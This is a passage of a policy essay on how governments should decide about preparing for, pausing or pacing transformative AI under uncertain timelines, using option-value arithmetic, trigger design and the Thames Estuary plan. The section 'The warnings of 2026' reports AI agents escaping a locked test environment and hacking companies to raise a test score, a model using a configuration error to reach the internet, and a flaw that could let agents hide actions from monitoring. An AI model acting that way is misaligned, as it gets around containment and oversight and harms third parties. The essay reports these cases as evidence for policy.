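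Even a small chance of such a disaster can change the decision. Suppose the chance of arrival is 80%, and at that level the expected loss from a pause is $90 billion lower than from preparing. If the pause could let a reckless rival take the lead and cause an extra $2,000 billion of damage, a 4.5% chance of that would cancel the advantage. Calling the pause the cautious option doesn't settle the question. Ministers need at least a rough idea of whether the chance is nearer 1% or 10%, and they should apply the same scrutiny to the chance that refusing to pause would be disastrous.

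Sunstein thinks no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases and people have to use judgement. He still considers it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That attitude is sensible when the precautions waste $10 billion, but it is much harder to accept for an unnecessary pause, which could waste hundreds of billions of dollars and lead to the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

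## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

So far, the ministers have had to choose immediately between doing nothing, preparing and pausing. They could also wait a year before deciding. If transformative AI arrives early, they will regret the lost time, but what they learn in that year might keep them from acting on a false alarm.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists studying the loss of wilderness worked out the value of waiting. A government considering a dam in a wild valley doesn't know how much people will value the valley in thirty years. If it waits, it can still build the dam, but once it floods the valley, nobody can restore it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference gives preservation extra value if people expect to learn more, even for a government that is indifferent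 to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD lists three conditions for this extra value, known as option value or quasi-option value: uncertainty, a step that nobody can undo, and a chance to learn more before taking it.

For the ministers, the step they can't undo is spending $10 billion on preparation. Suppose that if they wait, a warning will come within a year whenever transformative AI is on its way, and never otherwise. They would then spend the $10 billion only when they needed to. But preparing a year late would avert $200 billion of damage instead of $400 billion. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, the expected gains in billions of dollars are

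acting now: 400p − 10

waiting: p × (200 − 10) = 190p

Acting now and waiting are equally good when p is 10/210, or about 4.8%, so waiting is better only when p is lower than that. If the warning comes in only half of the cases in which arrival is real, waiting gains 95p and is better only when p is below about 3.3%.

| Chance of arrival | Act now | Wait, warning always comes | Wait, warning comes half the time |
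|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4% | 6 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 70 | 38 | 19 |

At 4%, preparing now has a positive expected value, but that doesn't settle whether to act today, because waiting for a reliable warning is better still. At 2%, the adviser who opposes preparing should still want somebody to watch for the warning, because ministers who ignore AI altogether gain nothing.

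In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. At 4%, ministers who had already ruled out acting now would gain $7.6 billion from the chance to learn. Ministers who could still act now would gain only $1.6 billion, because by waiting they would give up the $6 billion that acting now would bring. An official who quotes $7.6 billion as the benefit of waiting overstates it almost fivefold.

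False warnings make waiting less attractive. If the warning also came in a fifth of the cases in which AI wasn't about to arrive, waiting would be better only if the probability of arrival were below about 3.8%. Lead time matters far more. If the ministers could prepare quickly enough to avert $390 billion in losses even when they started after a warning, waiting would be better at any probability below 50%.

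They could also divide the work. Suppose they spend $3 billion now on whatever takes longest to build and hold the other $7 billion until a warning comes. If this averts $350 billion in losses, the expected gain at 10% is 0.10 × 343 − 3, or about $31 billion, slightly more than from doing everything now. That assumes a perfect warning. If the warning came only half the time, and the first $3 billion of work was useless by itself, the gain would fall to about $14 billion.

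### Irreversible steps on both sides

In the wilderness case only one choice is irreversible, but with AI several are, so people on opposite sides can each claim to be keeping options open. A supporter of a pause can say that nobody may be able to recall a dangerous system once it exists. An opponent can answer that a country that pauses might permanently lose its lead, or that a bad law might outlast the reason for it. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments may lock in poorly designed rules if they act too early, or lose the chance to govern AI meaningfully if they act too late.

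Most laws are easier to reverse than a catastrophe, though repeal can take years and companies that have adapted to a rule may defend it. The effect of restrictions on America's lead over China is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models, copy proven methods and draw on the same ideas. If American companies held back new models for longer, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are for moderate restrictions. A complete American halt lasting longer than the present gap could still let China catch up.

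The wilderness argument also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. It roughly fits the ministers' decision about preparing, because AI companies will go on producing evidence whatever the ministers do. (Testing staff would learn more from it, which is a small extra reason to hire them early.)

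It fits a pause less well, since researchers learn a lot about dangerous AI by studying AI that already exists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal during a slowdown.

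Another way to wait is to let companies release their products and make them pay for any harm. The economist Joshua Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability avoids banning products that would have proved harmless. But a company can't pay for $2 trillion of damage if it is worth less than that, and compensation can't help people who have died.

### Slow adoption of a risky technology

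In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied option value to using AI rather than preparing for it. Their model economy has many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They suggest schools as a real example, because it may be impossible to remove language models from classrooms even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

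Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but every year without one is mildly good news. In their numerical example, the initial chance is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch once its extra output this year exceeds

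yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it can't

The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the new technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster, with damage worth one to five times their output. They also assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and that people discount the future at 4% a year. The new technology should then take about 40 years to spread through the whole economy if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

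In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. With a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is $500. The benefits grow too, but people who wait a few years lose only a small part of a very long stream of benefits, while damage they can't undo lasts forever.

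The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman add that quick adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If they learn faster from early use, a government might do better to experiment in a few sectors.

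The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for transformative AI. The mathematics requires the discount rate to be higher than the technology's growth rate, so it does not apply to growth of 30% a year unless people care extraordinarily little about the future. Years without harm are also reassuring only if the harm could already have happened, and several safe years with weak systems reveal little about much stronger ones. A more dependable result is that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

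### Whether a warning will come in time

In the two-period example, the ministers receive a warning within a year. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that such a warning is unlikely. He expects the uncertainty about timing to last until the events arrive, when only hasty reactions will still be possible. Waiting for certainty is therefore itself a choice, and one of the bluntest and least effective available to a minister.

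Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thought a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone leave without embarrassment, since they all know that the others have heard it. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky expected no AI result to work like a fire alarm, because respected people would always disagree about what it meant. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

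Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people often act against dangers without any such signal, and often ignore real fire alarms. Weaker evidence can also make it easier for people to speak and act, so they needn't stay passive just because no single decisive moment comes. On Grace's view, the ministers can improve their chances by collecting and publishing evidence, whereas on Yudkowsky's they should expect to act while many sensible people still think it is premature.

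In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, called the governments' problem an "evidence dilemma." Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave a country unprepared, or make protection impossible if AI improves suddenly. The phrase describes the problem well but doesn't indicate which risk is larger. For the ministers, that depends on the measure, since a $10 billion preparation needs much weaker evidence than a $400 billion pause.

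### The warnings of 2026

Events in 2026 have partly tested these arguments. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and says it forced the company to pause its own training.

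In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, agents that OpenAI had told to attack its defences found previously unknown flaws. Outside evaluators also reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

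Anthropic slowed down without a new incident to prompt it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards first and had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to making them safe, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

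Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the developers, who stopped some of their work without waiting for everyone to agree that AGI was near. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the pauses of 2026 were short, each company could order its own, and OpenAI's first pause didn't prevent the September escape.

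Ord's claim has held up better. The incidents showed that developers had trouble controlling their systems, but not when transformative AI would arrive. Governments did not respond as the developers had. In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called rogue behaviour by AI models a "warning shot" in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). By the end of November there were no new federal laws on the matter and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

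A warning helps the ministers only if their government acts on it. If a warning comes in 80% of real cases and the government responds to half of those warnings, it prepares in 40% of real cases. At a 10% chance of arrival, waiting then gains $7.6 billion, compared with $30 billion for acting now.

They might also have less than a year to respond. Amodei worries that in six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's guess, and he wants a slowdown. If he is right, a testing centre that takes two years to staff would open too late, even if ministers had ordered it on the day of the July announcement.

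### Buying the ability to slow down

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for government help building the means to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. The signatories wanted this effort to be international, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a pause.

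This allowed people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter article by Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a comment from Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao thought humanity would survive only if companies slowed down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, but most employees did not. By one count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories were 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's.

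The running example shows why such an ability can be worth having before anyone wants to use it. Suppose the ministers put the chance of arrival at 20%, far below the 65% at which a pause beats preparing. New test results have a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 90%, and will otherwise lower it to about 12%. At 90%, a pause has an expected loss $150 billion lower than preparing, so being able to pause is worth

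0.10 × 150 = 15

or $15 billion today. If the government would lose its nerve half the time, the value falls to $7.5 billion.

But a government that can pause may also do so for bad reasons. At a 12% chance of arrival, a pause is about $317 billion worse than preparing. If having the tools led the government to pause in 5% of the cases when the evidence was reassuring, the expected cost would be about $14 billion, enough to cancel nearly all of the gain. The value of the tools therefore depends on rules about who can use them and what evidence they need. The design should address the fear of misuse, even though Mowshowitz dismisses opponents who cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for cooperation.

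Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had the opposite criticism. He was glad the statement existed, but thought phrases such as "develop security measures" made superintelligence sound like an ordinary engineering problem. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but thought many signatories would not have signed it. Tim Fist, whom he cites, noted that the statement didn't specify any interventions or offer evidence that would convince lawmakers. A reader doubted that the statement would persuade an American government so unwilling to give international bodies any control over important technology.

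Amodei's September essay went further than the statement, because he wanted companies to slow capability improvements immediately. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

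His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. The evaluators would make it possible to slow down later, since no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it.

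In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf says bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. Evaluators paid well by the AI companies would depend on them, and poorly paid evaluators would soon apply for jobs at those companies. These are strong reasons to put evaluators under public authority, but not to go without them.

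An agreement among competitors to slow down also raises a legal problem. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American competition lawyers fear it could be an illegal cartel. A government could exempt safety agreements, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Demis Hassabis has proposed an American standards body that could coordinate a slowdown, which would at least take the decision out of private meetings. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that industry would pay for it, so Karpf's worry about who employs the inspectors would remain.

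The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, were hostile to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing saw Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Their opposition makes an early global slowdown unlikely. It is a weaker reason not to develop ways to verify compliance with one, because a government that changed its mind after a disaster would have no time to invent them.

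In the second part of his essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to turn much of the plan into law. He suggested compulsory audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the common objection that compliance costs burden small developers most. Hassabis would exempt models that aren't at the frontier, which would remove much of that burden, but people could still download a smaller model and remove its safeguards.

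## Choosing measures and deciding when to revise them

The ministers could pay for the ability to pause, but their officials can also propose dozens of other measures, from laboratories to new laws. The ministers need a way to sort them without first settling when transformative AI will arrive.

### Five questions for each measure

For every proposal, the ministers should ask what it costs, how long it takes to have its full effect, and what it would be worth if transformative AI didn't come until 2050. They should also ask how easily a later government could undo it and what harm it would do if the forecast behind it were wrong. Apart from the British budget, the answers below are rough judgements.

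| | Testing body | Income support that can expand quickly | Licensing law for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £100 million in Britain | modest until payments begin | small for the government, perhaps large for developers |
| Lead time | a year or two to recruit staff and get access to models | several years | a year or more to pass, longer to write standards |
| Value if arrival is late | high, since ordinary AI needs testing too | high in any recession | low if the rules describe outdated technology |
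| Ease of reversal | easy | hard once people rely on the payments | slow |
| Harm if the forecast is wrong | little | little if payments never begin | small developers may give up |

RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* compares the UK AI Security Institute's £100 million in funding with €46 million for the EU's AI Office. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving, a body that costs £100 million pays for itself on average if it would avert £2 billion of damage in that event. Ministers should fund such a body now, because they can't assemble one during an emergency.

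Income support is slower to build. Sarma and colleagues estimate that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs would take years of legislative and administrative work. But the government can build the system early and start payments only when people lose their jobs. If the system costs $2 billion and the payments would cost $100 billion a year, preparing for job losses that never happen wastes at most $2 billion.

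The licensing law does worst, mainly because other people bear the consequences of the government's mistakes. The ministers could split it, starting with registration and incident reporting, which cost developers little and would show the government who is training large models. Officials could draft the licensing rules at the same time, and parliament could decide later whether to bring them into force.

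### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

A plan can pass all five questions and still depend on an assumption that nobody has noticed. Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in a 2003 RAND study, is a way to find such assumptions. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to see how the plan would perform under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they amend the plan and test it again. Because no amendment removes every weakness, they also add signposts to the plan, which are observable signs that one of the remaining bad futures may be coming.

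Whether the ministers' $10 billion preparation programme is worth its cost depends partly on two assumptions, the chance that transformative AI arrives and the damage the programme would avert if it does. The programme loses money on average if the product of the two is below $10 billion. To break even, it must avert $200 billion of damage if the chance of arrival is 5%, but only $20 billion if the chance is 50%. It is therefore most likely to lose money when arrival is unlikely and the programme works badly. The ministers can investigate how well the programme works much more easily than the chance of arrival.

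Crisis exercises can help identify which measures to prepare. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments in the exercises had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them, and that international negotiations were too slow to help. In another exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants concluded that a detailed response plan and the means to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly had to be in place before the crisis.

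Suppose the preparation has an even chance of averting $400 billion or only $20 billion, perhaps because developers might withhold what officials need to know. At a 10% chance of arrival, buying all of it now has an expected gain, in billions of dollars, of

0.10 × 210 − 10 = 11

If the ministers first spend $1 billion of the budget on exercises that reveal which case they are in, and spend the other $9 billion only if the programme works, the gain is

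0.5 × (0.10 × 400 − 9) − 1 = 14.5

This assumes that the exercises give the right answer and cause no delay. Real exercises would sometimes give the wrong answer and would cause some delay, but they would also suggest fixes, such as legally requiring developers to share information in an emergency.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Flood planners in London have used a related method, called adaptive pathways, for more than a decade. A pathway is a sequence of measures with set points at which planners can change course. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains how to construct one. The planners list what drives the danger, such as rising seas or ageing walls, and choose something measurable for each. They fix the threshold at which they would have to act, list the possible actions, and estimate how long each would take. Then they work backwards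 to the date by which somebody has to decide.

One of their indicators is how often the Thames Barrier, which protects London from storm surges, has to close. The barrier becomes less reliable above about 70 closures a year, so the planners would raise the river walls upstream before closures reach that level. Suppose, with invented figures, that the barrier closes 20 times a year and the number grows by two a year. It would reach 70 in 25 years, and if raising the walls takes 15 years, the planners need to decide within ten. If closures might grow by 2.5 a year, the threshold could come in 20 years, and the planners should decide within five.

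The London plan had four possible pathways that all began with the same steps (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021), so planners could start work in 2012 without knowing how far the sea would rise. By March 2025 they had completed the first ten years of work, a programme of more than £450 million that improved protection for over 34,000 homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*.

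The planners also revised the plan on schedule, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results of the first full review. The agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040. Two replacement options had been favourites, but the costs and benefits of all the options had become more similar, so the agency kept them all open. It also found that planning the downstream works would take 10 to 15 years rather than five.

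Nobody knows whether London has flooded less than it would have under a fixed plan, but the planners did find and correct large errors before they became expensive. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. The ministers have less time to correct errors because their whole planning period is only five years. The underestimate of planning time should worry them most, since they may be equally wrong about how quickly they can staff a laboratory.

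### Measures for any arrival date

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies much as the Thames planners sorted floodworks. Technical expertise, testing, systems for tracking AI progress and forums for international talks are worth having no matter when AGI arrives, because they build the capacity to respond and don't depend on one technical approach. Other policies suit only some timelines. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI arrives early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs works only if there is time to react.

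They also recommend waiting for different evidence in different fields. Security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Economic measures can respond to observed job losses and wage changes, provided the government has already set up a way to make payments. Support for AI research should continue whatever the evidence shows.

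That last recommendation follows from their aim of keeping America in the lead. Subsidies for AI research can bring the arrival date forward, so ministers who are considering a pause could be paying to speed up the technology they may want to slow down. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of their preparations won't be ready in time.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* tests European policies more systematically. Its evaluators judged how more than 40 measures would perform in five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement, and kept 20. One of the six they rated most urgent, a unified European capital market, also got the lowest mark for political tractability and the highest for difficulty, so a measure that is useful in every future might still never be adopted. The think tank warns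 against choosing only some of the 20, because missing parts would undermine the rest.

A different RAND proposal starts from the danger of war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They model this strategy on the Cold War. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear weapons, which gave both a reason to strike first. By the late 1960s, enough weapons could survive an attack for leaders to wait and think. In a September podcast from RAND (2026), Mueller compares AI progress to river rapids that a government can barely steer through, so its main task is to keep the boat upright.

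Rideout suits ministers who don't know when transformative AI will arrive, because a country that can absorb a shock has less reason to panic at a rumour that its rival is about to succeed. But the Cold War superpowers had more than a decade to make their nuclear weapons survivable, and another essay, listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, argues that states won't have that long to prepare for AGI. Rideout is also mainly meant for conflict between states, so it would do less against AI that escaped every state's control.

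RAND proposes that the president of the European Commission ask a respected figure to write an "AGI Preparedness Report" within about six months, covering Europe's economic independence, the readiness of its institutions and international stability. The model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* says governments have implemented 11% of Draghi's nearly 400 recommendations. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) checked 27 of them on AI and advanced technology and found the most progress where legislation and money backed them. An AI report would need a budget and draft laws attached, or the six months spent writing it would delay preparation.

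In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents and recover from them. They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful AI because better defences work whoever has the technology. Restrictions get harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build, and they leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose failure would then affect everyone.

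Their case is convincing for hacking, because defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before attackers do. It is weaker for engineered diseases, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months, so restricting access for even a year could give defenders time they need. Resilience should still come first, because it helps even if the restrictions fail. Jackson (2026) also argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

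The ministers can fund testers and stronger cyber defences under any of these schemes. The schemes differ on the licensing law and what evidence should lead a government to activate it.

### Two triggers and the measurements

Sarma and colleagues say governments should reconsider any plan that assumes transformative AI will arrive late if, for example, AI becomes able to complete multi-week software projects on its own or more than half of AI research is automated.

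For software, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, five times that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a fivefold increase would take 2.3 doublings, or about nine months, so models would reach 80 hours around February 2027.

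METR can't confirm this, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trigger also requires AI to work alone, and success half the time is a low standard for a project that someone depends on. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This suggests that AI was not yet close to meeting the trigger.

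The figures for AI research are even harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 post that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Yet Claude had already written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May. Whether the company had passed 50% therefore depends on whether "research" means writing code or directing the work. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the 26% figure. When outsiders had AI agents investigate questions from two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering but the papers' authors rejected both results, as Kirgis and colleagues reported in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

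The 50% threshold does have a rough meaning. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people must still do the rest, research speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work can at most double the pace, and automating 26% can raise it by at most about a third. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR later estimated, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. That would require automating at least 44% of the work, which is close to the trigger. But METR's 80% was a guess, and the calculation holds only if research always needs the same mix of tasks.

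Even a confirmed crossing wouldn't show that transformative AI was about to arrive. Suppose a crossing is three times as likely if arrival is within five years as if it isn't. A minister who put the probability of arrival within five years at 20% would then raise it to 43%. This wouldn't change which measure is better, because the $10 billion preparation was already justified at 20% and a pause doesn't beat it until 65%. If the other trigger is also crossed, she shouldn't triple her odds again, since much of AI research is software work and the two triggers would probably move together.

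### Why triggers fail

A trigger is useful only if it leaves time to act, and that is difficult when an indicator grows exponentially. To be ready when the indicator reaches its threshold, the ministers have to start when it reaches

threshold × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times in the two years it takes to staff a testing centre. Ministers who need the centre open when AI can do 80-hour projects should therefore order it when the horizon is 80/64 hours, or 75 minutes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 214. The horizon had therefore passed 75 minutes by August 2025, before most ministers had heard of the metric. Triggers suit measures that take weeks or months, such as releasing money or activating a law that parliament has already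 passed. For slower measures, ministers have to rely on the probability they hold today.

People will also dispute whether AI has crossed a threshold, especially if they would have to pay for the response. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could quote Anthropic's 26%, and a campaigner for regulation could quote the 80%.

A measure can also stop being useful as models improve. Once a test is saturated, a model that has only just mastered it and one that is far more capable get about the same score. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best models were still well below expert level. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

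For such reasons, Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think nobody can specify the right threshold or response far enough in advance. They would rather use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary.

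But a government that promises only to reassess can keep reassessing indefinitely. A firmer promise can also fail if its maker is free to withdraw it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It did postpone a training run in November, but it chose the reasons and the length of the delay itself.

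The main argument for making triggers legally binding is that companies may not keep voluntary promises once a trigger is met. The downsides of acting are immediate and fall on the people who have to decide, while the benefits are uncertain and go mostly to others. A company that keeps its promise also puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that made none. A law would apply to all domestic companies at once, although it would not stop foreign ones.

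How far a law should bind depends on the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example, the ability to pause was worth $15 billion, or half that if the government would lose its nerve half the time. A binding trigger would recover the lost $7.5 billion. It would also force a pause whenever the test wrongly signalled danger, at a cost of about $317 billion. Reassuring evidence comes 90% of the time in that example, so if e is the chance of a false signal in those cases, the binding trigger is worthwhile only if

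0.90 × e × 317 < 7.5

which means that e must be below 2.6%. Nobody knows the error rate of any present measure of AI progress, let alone that it is so low.

Preparation is different. Suppose ministers at a 10% chance of arrival have decided to wait for a warning before spending the $10 billion, and would ignore half of the genuine ones. If a warning always comes when arrival is real, binding them to act gains $9.5 billion. False signals would cost at most $9 billion even if they came every time, so the rule pays for itself however unreliable the test is. (Ministers in that position would do better still to prepare at once.)

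The Thames plan offers a compromise for the expensive measures by setting a 2040 deadline for deciding about the barrier while leaving the decision open. Similarly, an AI law could release emergency funds automatically when independent testers report that a threshold has been crossed, and give the government 60 days to publish its decision on a pause, with reasons. The law could also require a review every six months even if no threshold has been crossed, in case the tests have stopped working, and end any emergency restrictions after a year unless parliament renews them.

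## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

No government, foundation or student can prepare equally well for every arrival date. A crisis team that is ready next spring suits early arrival and a new university department suits late arrival, but both need money and skilled people. It is usually a mistake to divide effort in proportion to the probability of each case, because the same work can achieve far more in one case than in the other. A minister who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 20% would usually do better to give that case more or less than 20% of the effort.

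What matters is the probability of each case multiplied by its leverage, which is how much a given amount of effort would achieve there. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. If p is the probability of early arrival and L is the leverage in the early case compared with the late one, the best share for the early case is

pL / (pL + 1 − p)

If early arrival has a 20% chance and work has three times the leverage in that case, the share of effort for early arrival is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. With that split, an extra hour has the same expected benefit whether it goes to preparing for early or late arrival, since 0.6/0.43 and 0.8/0.57 are both about 1.4, so moving an hour from one to the other would gain nothing.

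The ministers could decide to prepare without knowing where between 5% and 50% the probability of early arrival lay. Dividing the effort is harder because, with threefold leverage, the share for early arrival rises from 14% at a 5% probability to 75% at a 50% probability. Mistakes do fairly little harm, though. At a 20% probability, ministers who gave early arrival 20% of the effort instead of 43% would lose about as much as they would from a budget cut of one-eighth.

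The rule depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth researcher achieved as much as the first, all the effort should go to the case with the larger product, which in this example is late arrival (0.8, against 0.6 for early arrival).

### Where effort achieves more

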